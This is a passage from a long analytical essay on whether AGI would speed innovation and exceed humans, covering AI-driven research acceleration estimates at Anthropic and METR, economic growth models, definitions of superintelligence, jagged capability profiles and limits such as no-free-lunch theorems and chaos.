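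The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as the amount of AI-written code increased. AI could do more of the reviewing, but a model trained the same way as the one that wrote the code may miss the same mistakes. A flawed test is especially harmful when each model helps design the next, because researchers would select changes that raise the score without improving the model.

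AI has also struggled with whole research projects. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026, cited by Cunningham and colleagues) examines four attempts at autonomous research. It reports weaknesses both in research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and in carrying out the work. Four attempts are too few to show how common such failures are.

However, AI's judgement may be improving. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do next in AI research with its researchers' decisions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models from 2025 did better than the researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

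### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues put these parts together in a model of AI research. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. The condition is that

$$\text{return to research}\times\text{effect of AI capability on research}\times\text{effect of algorithms on AI capability} > 1$$

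Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying them gives the strength of the whole loop, so one low elasticity can stop the loop from sustaining itself.

The analysis sets the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the self-improvement loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, so each point must raise it by roughly 15% or more.

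The actual increase in productivity seems to have been less than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded, whereas 15% would have made them roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is probably too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening.

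An average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the gain rose from 6% per point to 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7% per point.

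Their conclusion is compatible with Tadepalli's because he asks whether progress would sustain itself if automation continued at its recent pace, while they ask whether AI already contributes enough for that to happen.

### Measurements inside AI companies

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The company divided this work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one, according to Tadepalli. It published only overall shares, so outsiders can't check the individual ratings. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

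OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. But the share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%.

Neither company's figure measures how quickly the models are improving. Anthropic has set a threshold for that, which it would reach if AI let it make two years of progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it did not believe it had reached this threshold. It then invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the claim.

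METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside measurement so far. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks interviewing staff and studying internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. Their best estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up.

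If better software had supplied about half of the earlier progress, as Davidson guessed for AI in general, software would have had to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. That is a large change in one year, but much less than the speedup of up to 12 times that some Anthropic employees reported from the latest model in informal polls. Workers may overestimate the benefit, and saving time on one task may only leave the work waiting on another.

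METR's estimate has serious limitations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

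Anthropic now says that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The dispute is about whether that condition holds. A doubled pace shows that AI is helping, but the pace could double again or settle at its new level. Anthropic was adding computing power throughout, so the data don't show what would have happened on fixed hardware. The commentator thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the analysis of possible bottlenecks is redacted.

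A longer record from several companies would be more informative. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published the history of its models' perplexity and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It covers only the first stage of training, but it could show whether that stage is accelerating across the industry.

### From better AI to faster innovation

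AGI could innovate at an unprecedented rate even if AI's self-improvement didn't sustain itself. As Davidson points out, AI research could go ten times as fast for a while before slowing down. In his example of such a temporary speed-up, AI still becomes eight times as efficient in just over a year. If that happened once AI could already do most scientific work, it would greatly enlarge the research workforce in every field.

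A self-sustaining loop might also do little for innovation outside computing. Cunningham and colleagues think that narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They imagine AI solving old mathematical puzzles and making breakthroughs in computational chemistry while progress in messier fields stays slow.

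## From discovery to widespread use

Even if AI made most of science ten times as fast, innovation would speed up only if people used the results. Someone has to turn each discovery into a product, get it approved by regulators (after clinical trials, if it is a medicine), make it in quantity and persuade others to change how they work. Economists disagree about how much these steps would delay AGI's effects on the economy. Some expect economic growth to change little for decades, while others think the world economy could grow by 30% a year.

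### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

They divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Developers build it into a product, such as a program that helps people write code. Individuals then learn what the product is good for, and eventually organisations, laws and customs adjust to it. Each stage limits how fast the process can go. A model may pass the bar exam, for example, but lawyers' daily work is different from the exam, so developers still have to make a product that does that work reliably. In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that some products improve only through use.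 Self-driving cars took decades partly because they had to learn on real roads.

In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that people don't necessarily use a technology just because they have access to it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. But some barriers to use can be easy to remove. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically.

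Other barriers lie outside the product. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can't remove such barriers by improving its own design, so their forecast doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. They admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

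### How factories adopted electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison is with electric motors. As they tell it, motors date from the 1880s, but factories became much more productive only in the 1920s. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts connected the machines to the shaft. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the rest. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. This often required a new building, so owners whose existing buildings were sound had little reason to switch quickly.

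AGI might have found the better layout much sooner, but the owners would still have had to pay for new buildings. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. AGI might redesign a factory and train its staff, which electric motors could not do.

As with clinical trials, a long delay doesn't by itself lower the rate of innovation, because many new technologies can move toward use at the same time. The rate stays low only if there is a limit on how many changes people can absorb at once. A hospital whose staff can learn two new procedures a year will adopt two a year whether researchers invent five or five thousand, although it can choose better ones from the longer list.

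### What the atomic bomb cost

Nuclear weapons were the clearest sudden jump in AI Impacts' survey of past technologies, but research accounted for little of their cost. *The price of the Manhattan Project*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), breaks down the $1.9 billion that the United States had spent by the end of 1945. About 80% went to the plants that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4%, and other research and development received another 4%. If an AI system had done all of that research for free, the project would have cost only about 8% less.

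Wellerstein also points out that German scientists understood much of the physics, but Germany never came close to an industrial programme. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

These proportions understate what better research could have achieved. The project built three kinds of uranium plants, reactors for plutonium, and heavy-water plants as a backup, partly because nobody knew which methods would work. Better knowledge might have made some of them unnecessary. The project also built its huge plants within about three years, so industrial construction can be fast when a government will pay for it.

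### When extra intelligence stops helping

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, turn this dependence on physical work into a model of the whole economy. They separate intelligence tasks, which people can do remotely, from physical tasks, which require someone or something to be there. Surgery counts as physical, even though it takes a great deal of thought. Output *Y* depends on physical production *P* and intelligence *I*:

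$$Y = \left[\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau) I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here τ (tau) is the weight of physical production, and ρ (rho) describes the strength of the bottleneck, as θ does in Benjamin Jones's model of research. Their key assumption is that ρ is negative, so physical production is essential, just as a perfect recipe still needs a cook. They use an elasticity of substitution of 0.6, which makes ρ about −0.67. If *I* grows without limit while *P* stays fixed, output levels off.

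The table shows the effect if the two inputs have equal weight, a value chosen here only for illustration.

| Intelligence (today = 1) | Output with physical production unchanged (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 |
| Unlimited | 2.8 |

The first tenfold increase in intelligence raises output more than all later increases combined. Even with gains capped in this way, if output rose 2.8-fold in ten years, the economy would grow by about 11% a year, far faster than the world economy has grown in any decade. Growth would then slow to the pace at which physical production expands.

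Nobody has measured how well intelligence can replace physical work. Kording and Marinescu take their elasticity of 0.6 from studies of how American manufacturers substitute machinery for labour. If the true elasticity were above 1, there would be no ceiling.

The model's ceiling also applies only to a fixed amount of physical production. Kording and Marinescu defend this assumption by comparing growth rates. The price of having AI do a given task has been halving about every six months, whereas the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, halving about every 13 years. American capital of all kinds grew by 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024. Physical production is therefore almost fixed compared with AI, unless AI learns to expand it.

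### Weak links in automation

The economists Charles Jones (not the Benjamin Jones who modelled research tasks) and Christopher Tonetti reach a similar conclusion in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), without treating physical work separately. They assume that every task in the economy is essential, so the weakest link limits total output. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so on this view an infinite supply of today's software would make the country only about 2% richer.

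In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task once a machine can do it as cheaply as a person. The switch saves nothing at first because the two costs are equal, but machines then improve at least three percentage points a year faster than people do. Within about 23 years, the machine's work costs half as much as a person's. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023.

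That estimate is only as reliable as their record of which tasks firms automated and when, which they compiled by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call this measurement "heroic" and describe the paper's numbers as preliminary.

They then run the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead starts to behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, incomes become infinite around 2060. Infinite incomes are impossible in a real economy, but the result shows that growth in the model keeps accelerating. In both cases automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, but growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last tasks.

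Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the fast case, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, is too slow. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti are willing to consider. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to how seriously they take weak links.

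The slow case is poor evidence about what AGI would do because it extends a history in which machines took over a few tasks at a time. AGI could take over most mental tasks within a short period, leaving weak links that are mostly physical. In the fast case, the rate claim comes true well before the explosion, since growth of 13% a year would already be unprecedented.

### The case for explosive growth

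Erdil and Besiroglu assume the opposite, that AI can replace human workers in most or all tasks. Even with a constant level of technology, their model produces economic growth of 30% a year by adding artificial workers. Their main argument also includes innovation, which makes growth accelerate.

Suppose an economy doubles its machines and artificial workers, but a shortage of something else, such as land, means that this multiplies output by only 1.87 (2^0.9). It also doubles its research effort. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate, from Bloom and colleagues' figures on how quickly ideas get harder to find, that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 25% (2^0.32). Together, the two effects multiply output by 2.33. Because output has grown more than inputs, the economy can double its inputs again sooner. This happens whenever the two exponents add up to more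 than 1, so growth could accelerate even if the first were as low as 0.7.

This loop works only if artificial workers can do nearly everything. Jones and Tonetti's model also produces an explosion once they can, so the two sides disagree mainly about how soon machines could do the last essential tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to the idea that automation would cause explosive growth, including regulation, scarce inputs and people's preference for human-made goods. They find none decisive, and they complain that critics often name a bottleneck without calculating how much growth it would permit. They give about even odds that widespread automation and then explosive growth will happen this century. This figure includes the chance that the automation never happens, so they must think explosive growth is more likely than not if it does. But they warn against confidence, because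 economists have never been able to test these models at growth rates close to those predicted.

### Robots that build robots

Explosive growth would require far more physical work than people can do. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how AI might provide it. They think AI would first direct human workers step by step, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with current physical technology and fully automated mental work, robots and their factories could build a complete copy of themselves about once a year. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

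A stock of robots that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade. American capital takes about 21 years to double at its recent growth rate of 3.4% a year. If Davidson and Hadshar are right, Kording and Marinescu's ceiling would still exist, but it would double every year.

The estimate is plausible for a single factory. A $20,000 robot that did the work of someone earning $40,000 a year would pay for itself in six months. But today's industrial robots can do only a small part of what a worker does, and the whole supply chain would also have to double. If the number of robots doubled every year while copper production took ten years to double, a copper shortage would soon limit how fast robots could be built. Robots could dig more mines, but the mines would still need land and permits. The forecast about microscopic machines is much more speculative. Bacteria show that very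 fast copying is physically possible, but nobody has built a general-purpose factory that can copy itself.

### Competition between firms and states

Competition could speed up adoption. If one carmaker halves its costs by using robots, its rivals have to do the same or lose their customers. Governments have a similar incentive when they fear a rival's army, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb. Erdil and Besiroglu think this would make it hard to restrain AI through regulation. Lasting restrictions would need worldwide coordination, and any country that ignored them could gain a great deal. Enforcement would also get harder as the cost of training AI systems fell.

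However, competition does little where customers have no alternative, as with air traffic control. It can also waste the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer and more thorough arguments, neither has an advantage, and the judge has more to read. Narayanan and Kapoor see such arms races in legal services and scientific research.

### What firms report so far

Early studies found that many firms had tried AI but few had built it deeply into their work. Kording and Marinescu cite a 2025 report, based on company disclosures and interviews, in which 40% of firms had adopted general-purpose language models but only 5% had successfully introduced custom AI tools. Similarly, Narayanan reports that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. He estimates that this use raised labour productivity by less than one percentage point.

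Studies that measured time saved also found small effects. Kording and Marinescu cite Danish research in which chatbots saved users about 3% of their time, and a 2024 American survey in which users reported saving 5.4%, or 1.4% when averaged over all workers. All these figures predate the recent agents.

These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow, but they also fit the opposing view. Erdil and Besiroglu predict explosive growth only once AI can replace workers across most of the economy, which current systems cannot do. A survey of factory owners in 1900 would also have found little benefit from electric motors, and it would not have helped predict their effect in the 1920s.

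Firms' earnings would not be conclusive evidence either. A firm that retrains its staff pays the costs before it sees the benefits. If all the firms in an industry adopt AI, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, so output may rise without an increase in profits.

Figures on physical production would be more informative once AGI exists. If the world's stock of factories, power stations and robots still grew by about 3% a year, Kording and Marinescu's model would look right, and the acceleration would mostly be limited to work people can do on a computer. If that stock began doubling every few years, new technologies could come into use at an unprecedented rate.

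## What exceeding humans in every context would mean

The claim that AGI would outperform humans in every context is separate from any claim about the pace of innovation. How plausible it is depends on which humans AGI is compared with, which tasks count, and what tools, time and money each side gets. A chess program on a phone beats any unaided person at chess, but it may lose to someone consulting a stronger program, and it can't do anything else.

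### Which humans

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks general AI systems by the share of people they outperform on most cognitive tasks. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median person, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and an "exceptional" one the 99th. Only a system at the top level, called artificial superintelligence, outperforms everyone.

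These percentiles count only adults who have the relevant skill. A system that knew a few phrases of Finnish would know more Finnish than the median adult, who knows none, but less than the median Finnish speaker. Genewein and colleagues equate their own AGI with the "competent" level, but at specialised tasks the median skilled adult is far better than the median person.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, suggest comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition, and would report the percentile a system reaches in each. Even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten would be worse than one adult in a hundred at each of them. Showing that a system beats everybody is harder. A system that only just beat the best of 1,000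 randomly chosen adults would, on average, still be worse than about one adult in a thousand, or more than five million people worldwide.

The best human performer also differs from task to task. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* points out that an AI system can be an expert in every complex subject at once, while a person can be an expert in only one or two. AI could therefore be more capable overall than any individual long before it outdid the best specialist in every subject.

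Organisations set a higher standard than individuals. Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with the best that tens of thousands of coordinated experts could achieve in ten years. In chess, using a large group as the standard makes little difference, since Kasparov beat a team of thousands. But nobody could design an airliner alone, so a system could outperform every individual at that task and still do far worse than an aircraft manufacturer.

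### Tools, time and money

Genewein and colleagues compare AI with human experts who have only the technology of 2010, because human abilities grow as technology improves. Without a fixed date, people could match any superintelligence by building one of their own and asking it to do the task. But the date also makes the standard easier to meet, so a system could count as superintelligent and still lose to people using the AI tools of 2026. Frey makes a similar comparison when he says that a "last invention" would have to outperform people who are using AGI.

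AlphaFold arguably exceeds what a large group of human experts could do at one narrow task, finding the structures of proteins. If 30,000 biologists each took six months to measure a protein's structure, they would finish 600,000 structures in ten years, while AlphaFold's database contains over 200 million predictions. AlphaFold isn't superintelligent, because it does only one kind of task.

Morris and colleagues leave open whether people should have tools when they are compared with AI, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For a self-driving car, the useful comparison is a driver with modern safety aids, because that is what the car would replace. Burnell and colleagues would give people and AI the same tools, and would test an AI system together with its built-in software. They admit that the same model would then look more intelligent when its developer gave it better software,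 just as a person would look more intelligent with a calculator.

Whether AI exceeds humans also depends on cost. If an AI uses $10,000 of computing to write a slightly better report than a freelancer who charges $100, it exceeds the freelancer only where cost doesn't matter.

Genewein and colleagues also describe a stricter definition of superintelligence, "human obsolescence", under which a system would perform virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. Suppose an AI system gets 95% of diagnoses right and doctors get 85%. If doctors who reviewed its answers corrected one in five of its mistakes and added none of their own, the combination would reach 96%. The system is better than the doctors, but they still improve its results, so it doesn't meet the stricter definition.

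Exceeding humans in every context could be a much higher bar than innovating at an unprecedented rate, because people with AI tools might remain useful to very capable systems. Genewein and colleagues decide against using this bar partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would have no role. Even if people could no longer improve the system's thinking, they would still be needed to direct it towards results they find worthwhile.

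| Standard | Whom AI has to match or beat | On which tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | The median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks |
| Expert AGI | 90% of skilled adults | Most cognitive tasks |
| Exceptional AGI | 99% of skilled adults | Most cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence (Morris and colleagues) | Every individual | Most cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence (Genewein and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years with 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks of human interest |
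| Human obsolescence | The same AI system with a large group of people helping it | General performance |

None of these standards requires superiority at literally every task.

### Every task, most tasks or the average

Morris and colleagues expect a system to need to pass a very high percentage of tasks to reach a level, but probably not 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being consistently good at everything. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that these levels treat every system as either narrow or general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they instead propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

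A system can meet a standard of "most tasks" and still have a serious weakness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a system ahead of people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. The other 20% might include metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own work. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that this ability lets people recover from a series of errors, even if a machine is better at each step.

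A machine could be more accurate than a person at every step of a task and still complete the whole task correctly less often, if the person catches more errors. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one uncorrected error ruins it. A machine that gets each step right 99% of the time but never notices its errors will succeed about 61% of the time. A person who gets each step right only 95% of the time but corrects nine out of ten errors will succeed about 78% of the time.

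A model can score above the human level on average and still do worse than the average person on some tests. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on two tests. The model scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in a hard mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, so its average across the two was about half a standard deviation above the human level.

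### The highest possible average

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are among Genewein's colleagues, proposed in 2007 to define intelligence itself as an average. The Legg–Hutter score of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here μ runs over every environment that a computer program could generate, each with its own rule for awarding points. *V* is the total number of points the agent can expect to earn in that environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The weights are the same as in Solomonoff induction, so simple environments count far more than complex ones. An environment that takes 100 more bits to describe has about 10³⁰ times less weight.

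Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, has the highest possible score. It uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of each course of action, then chooses the one with the highest expected total reward. It gathers information only when it expects doing so to increase its later reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows what the best conceivable general intelligence would be like.

Even AIXI is not the best agent in every environment. For example, an agent might get one chance to open one of two closed doors, with the prize behind the left door in one possible world and behind the right door in another. If the program for the first world is one bit shorter, AIXI gives that world twice the weight and opens the left door. An agent that always opens the right door does worse on average, winning a third of the weighted total instead of two thirds, but it beats AIXI in the second world,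 only because its fixed choice happens to suit that world.

Humans suit their world less by accident, because evolution prepared them for it. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a specialised method may outperform AIXI on a particular set of tests, although AIXI eventually does better as the set becomes broader. So the highest possible average doesn't guarantee superiority in every context, and more intelligence cannot change that. This objection is decisive only against the most literal form of the claim that AGI would exceed humans in every context. It doesn't identify any task at which people would keep their advantage, and an AI system trained on human writing and video starts with some of the preparation that evolution gave humans.

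The score also has little to do with most human concerns. Simple environments dominate it, and a task like running a hospital adds little because it would take a very long program to describe. Genewein and colleagues note that one could restrict the average to tasks of present or future human interest, but doing so strictly would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI.

### No free lunch

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that a truly general intelligence is impossible. They rely on the "no free lunch" theorems associated with David Wolpert and William Macready, under which no method of learning or search is best for every problem. If all possible problems count equally, every method does equally well on average.

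Suppose a forecaster has recorded whether the sun rose on each of 19 mornings and has to predict the twentieth. Only two possible records of all 20 mornings begin with 19 sunrises, one ending with another sunrise and the other with darkness. If all records are equally likely, predicting a sunrise is no better than predicting darkness. The same is true for any other record of the first 19 mornings, so every forecasting method is right half the time.

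Nearly all possible records have no pattern, unlike those of the world people live in. Of all strings of 1,000 zeros and ones, fewer than one in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. The theorems therefore average mostly over problems in which there is nothing to learn, and people would do no better than machines at those. This average is a poor measure of ability, because it would rate an experienced doctor no better than a coin toss.

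In a world with regularities, some methods are better than others. The theorems still show that a learner has to make assumptions, and that it will perform worse in a world where they are false. This is a reason to doubt that artificial general intelligence could exceed humans in every conceivable environment, but not that it could exceed them at everything people do on Earth.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, more practically, that a system with a fixed supply of energy has less to spend on each task as the number of tasks grows, so a specialist should beat it. This assumes that tasks compete more than they help one another, but they often share a great deal. Reading well, for example, helps with both law and medicine. A general system can also use specialists as tools. An AI assistant that can run a chess program doesn't need to be good at chess itself.

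### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, started a public dispute about this in late 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his claim on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks people seem general to themselves only because they can't see what they are unable to do. He gave the example of chess, which he said humans play badly because their brains have too little memory to search through many possible moves.

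Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it impressive that people had invented chess, even though they play it imperfectly.

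Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right that Hassabis's standard is very easy to meet. With unlimited memory and time, a home computer from 1980 could also compute anything computable, yet nobody would call it generally intelligent. But Hassabis is right that people can learn a wide range of things evolution never prepared them for, including how to build aircraft. The two sides mostly disagree about what to call this ability.

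The outcome matters little for the superiority claim. If human intelligence is specialised, machines should overtake people easily at tasks outside the speciality and only with difficulty at tasks within it. LeCun and his co-authors don't think people will stay ahead even at the tasks within it. They want the field to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do. This is close to the superiority claim, except that the system would have to learn each task first, and they would judge it by how quickly it did so.

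The two also partly agree about existing systems. In January, according to Fortune (2026), both doubted that large language models were a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI. Later in the year, according to The Decoder, Hassabis said AGI was possible within five years.

### A jagged profile

Researchers call a system "jagged" if it is far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. Many of AI's strongest results in 2026 were in mathematics and programming. Genewein and colleagues mention a system that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Another system found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted fixes. AI can also read a whole scientific literature in minutes, which Noahpinion counts as a superhuman ability.

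Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long tasks and reliable planning among AI's remaining weaknesses. Continual learning means getting better at a job through experience after training. A model may repeat a mistake that a new employee would usually avoid by the second week, unless somebody retrains the model or gives it a note to read. *Cognitive Dark Matter* adds that models have difficulty with common sense, producing genuinely new explanations and understanding how people feel.

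*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a small change in the wording or format of a question can turn a model's correct answer into a confident mistake. So a system that outperforms people at a task on average may still do worse than they do on some versions of it, and users can't easily tell which ones.

Like AI systems, people have uneven abilities. Noahpinion observes that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans. We consider humans intelligent even though they don't outperform other animals in every context, so it would be surprising if an AI had to outperform humans in every context to count as AGI.

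### Robots and physical tasks

Most definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks. Morris and colleagues think that physical abilities make a system more general but are not required for AGI. A system could therefore meet their definition without being able to change a nappy, and such a system would not exceed humans in every context.

Machines exceed people at physical work in settings that engineers have arranged for them, such as the robotic chemist's laboratory, but unfamiliar settings are harder. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed sending a robot into a random kitchen to make coffee. It would have to find the coffee maker and the mugs, handle objects it had never seen and clean up any spills. LeCun says that robots still cannot do what any cat can. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, are easier for computers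 than walking or seeing.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's survey *Physical AI* (October 2026) still treats general-purpose physical AI as a goal for researchers to work towards from "narrow automation". It covers problems such as skills that work in simulation but fail on a real robot, the sense of touch, and recovery from mistakes. Some physical mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone the way a bad edit in a program can. Robots also have to react in real time, so a system that takes a minute to find the right movement may be too late.

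AI could avoid some of these problems by directing human workers, as Davidson and Hadshar expect it to do at first. An untrained person might repair a boiler by following the AI's instructions through an earpiece. The AI would then exceed the person in knowledge of boiler repair but still need the person's hands.

### Whether the gaps are closing

Morris, Altman and colleagues measure jaggedness by the standard deviation of a system's scores relative to humans, which for two tests is half the difference between the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the average person on the puzzles and had a jaggedness of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 0.47 above it on the puzzles, so its jaggedness fell to 0.91.

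They offer this only to illustrate the method, and two tests give little information about a whole profile. The mathematics contest has only 15 questions, so even a perfect score is 2.5 standard deviations above the human average. If mathematical ability kept improving rapidly, the actual gap between it and visual reasoning could widen while the measured gap shrank.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. On its scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Progress was rapid and broad, but scores still varied widely between domains, with a severe weakness in storing long-term memories.

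Some weaknesses may last as long as current methods do. Morris, Altman and colleagues cite evidence that jaggedness is a structural property of current designs and of the way developers scale them up. Genewein and colleagues warn that progress may also be uneven. But a new design could remove a weakness that more computing power did not, and a gap in ability that seems fundamental today may need only better training data to close.

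The evidence is poorest for the abilities that matter most to this question. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, including several abilities that current AI supposedly lacks. Developers can more easily improve what they can measure, so the weaknesses that tests can detect may shrink faster than the rest.

A better test would let sceptics choose the tasks after the developers had finished the system. Morris and colleagues come close to suggesting this with a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. If sceptics searched for years and found only obscure tasks at which people were still better, that would be strong evidence that AI exceeded humans at virtually everything people care about. Such a search could not prove that AI exceeded humans in every context, because someone might later find a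 counterexample.

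## Where more intelligence may bring little advantage

A more intelligent system outperforms people only where intelligence affects the result. Extra intelligence doesn't help in tic-tac-toe, where any careful child can force a draw. People disagree about how much it helps in forecasting, persuasion and politics.

### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos therefore puts a ceiling on some abilities of any intelligence, however great. Suppose a measurement has an error of size ε, which doubles every τ days. The error reaches a size *E*, large enough to make the forecast useless, after

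$$T = \tau \log_2\frac{E}{\varepsilon}$$

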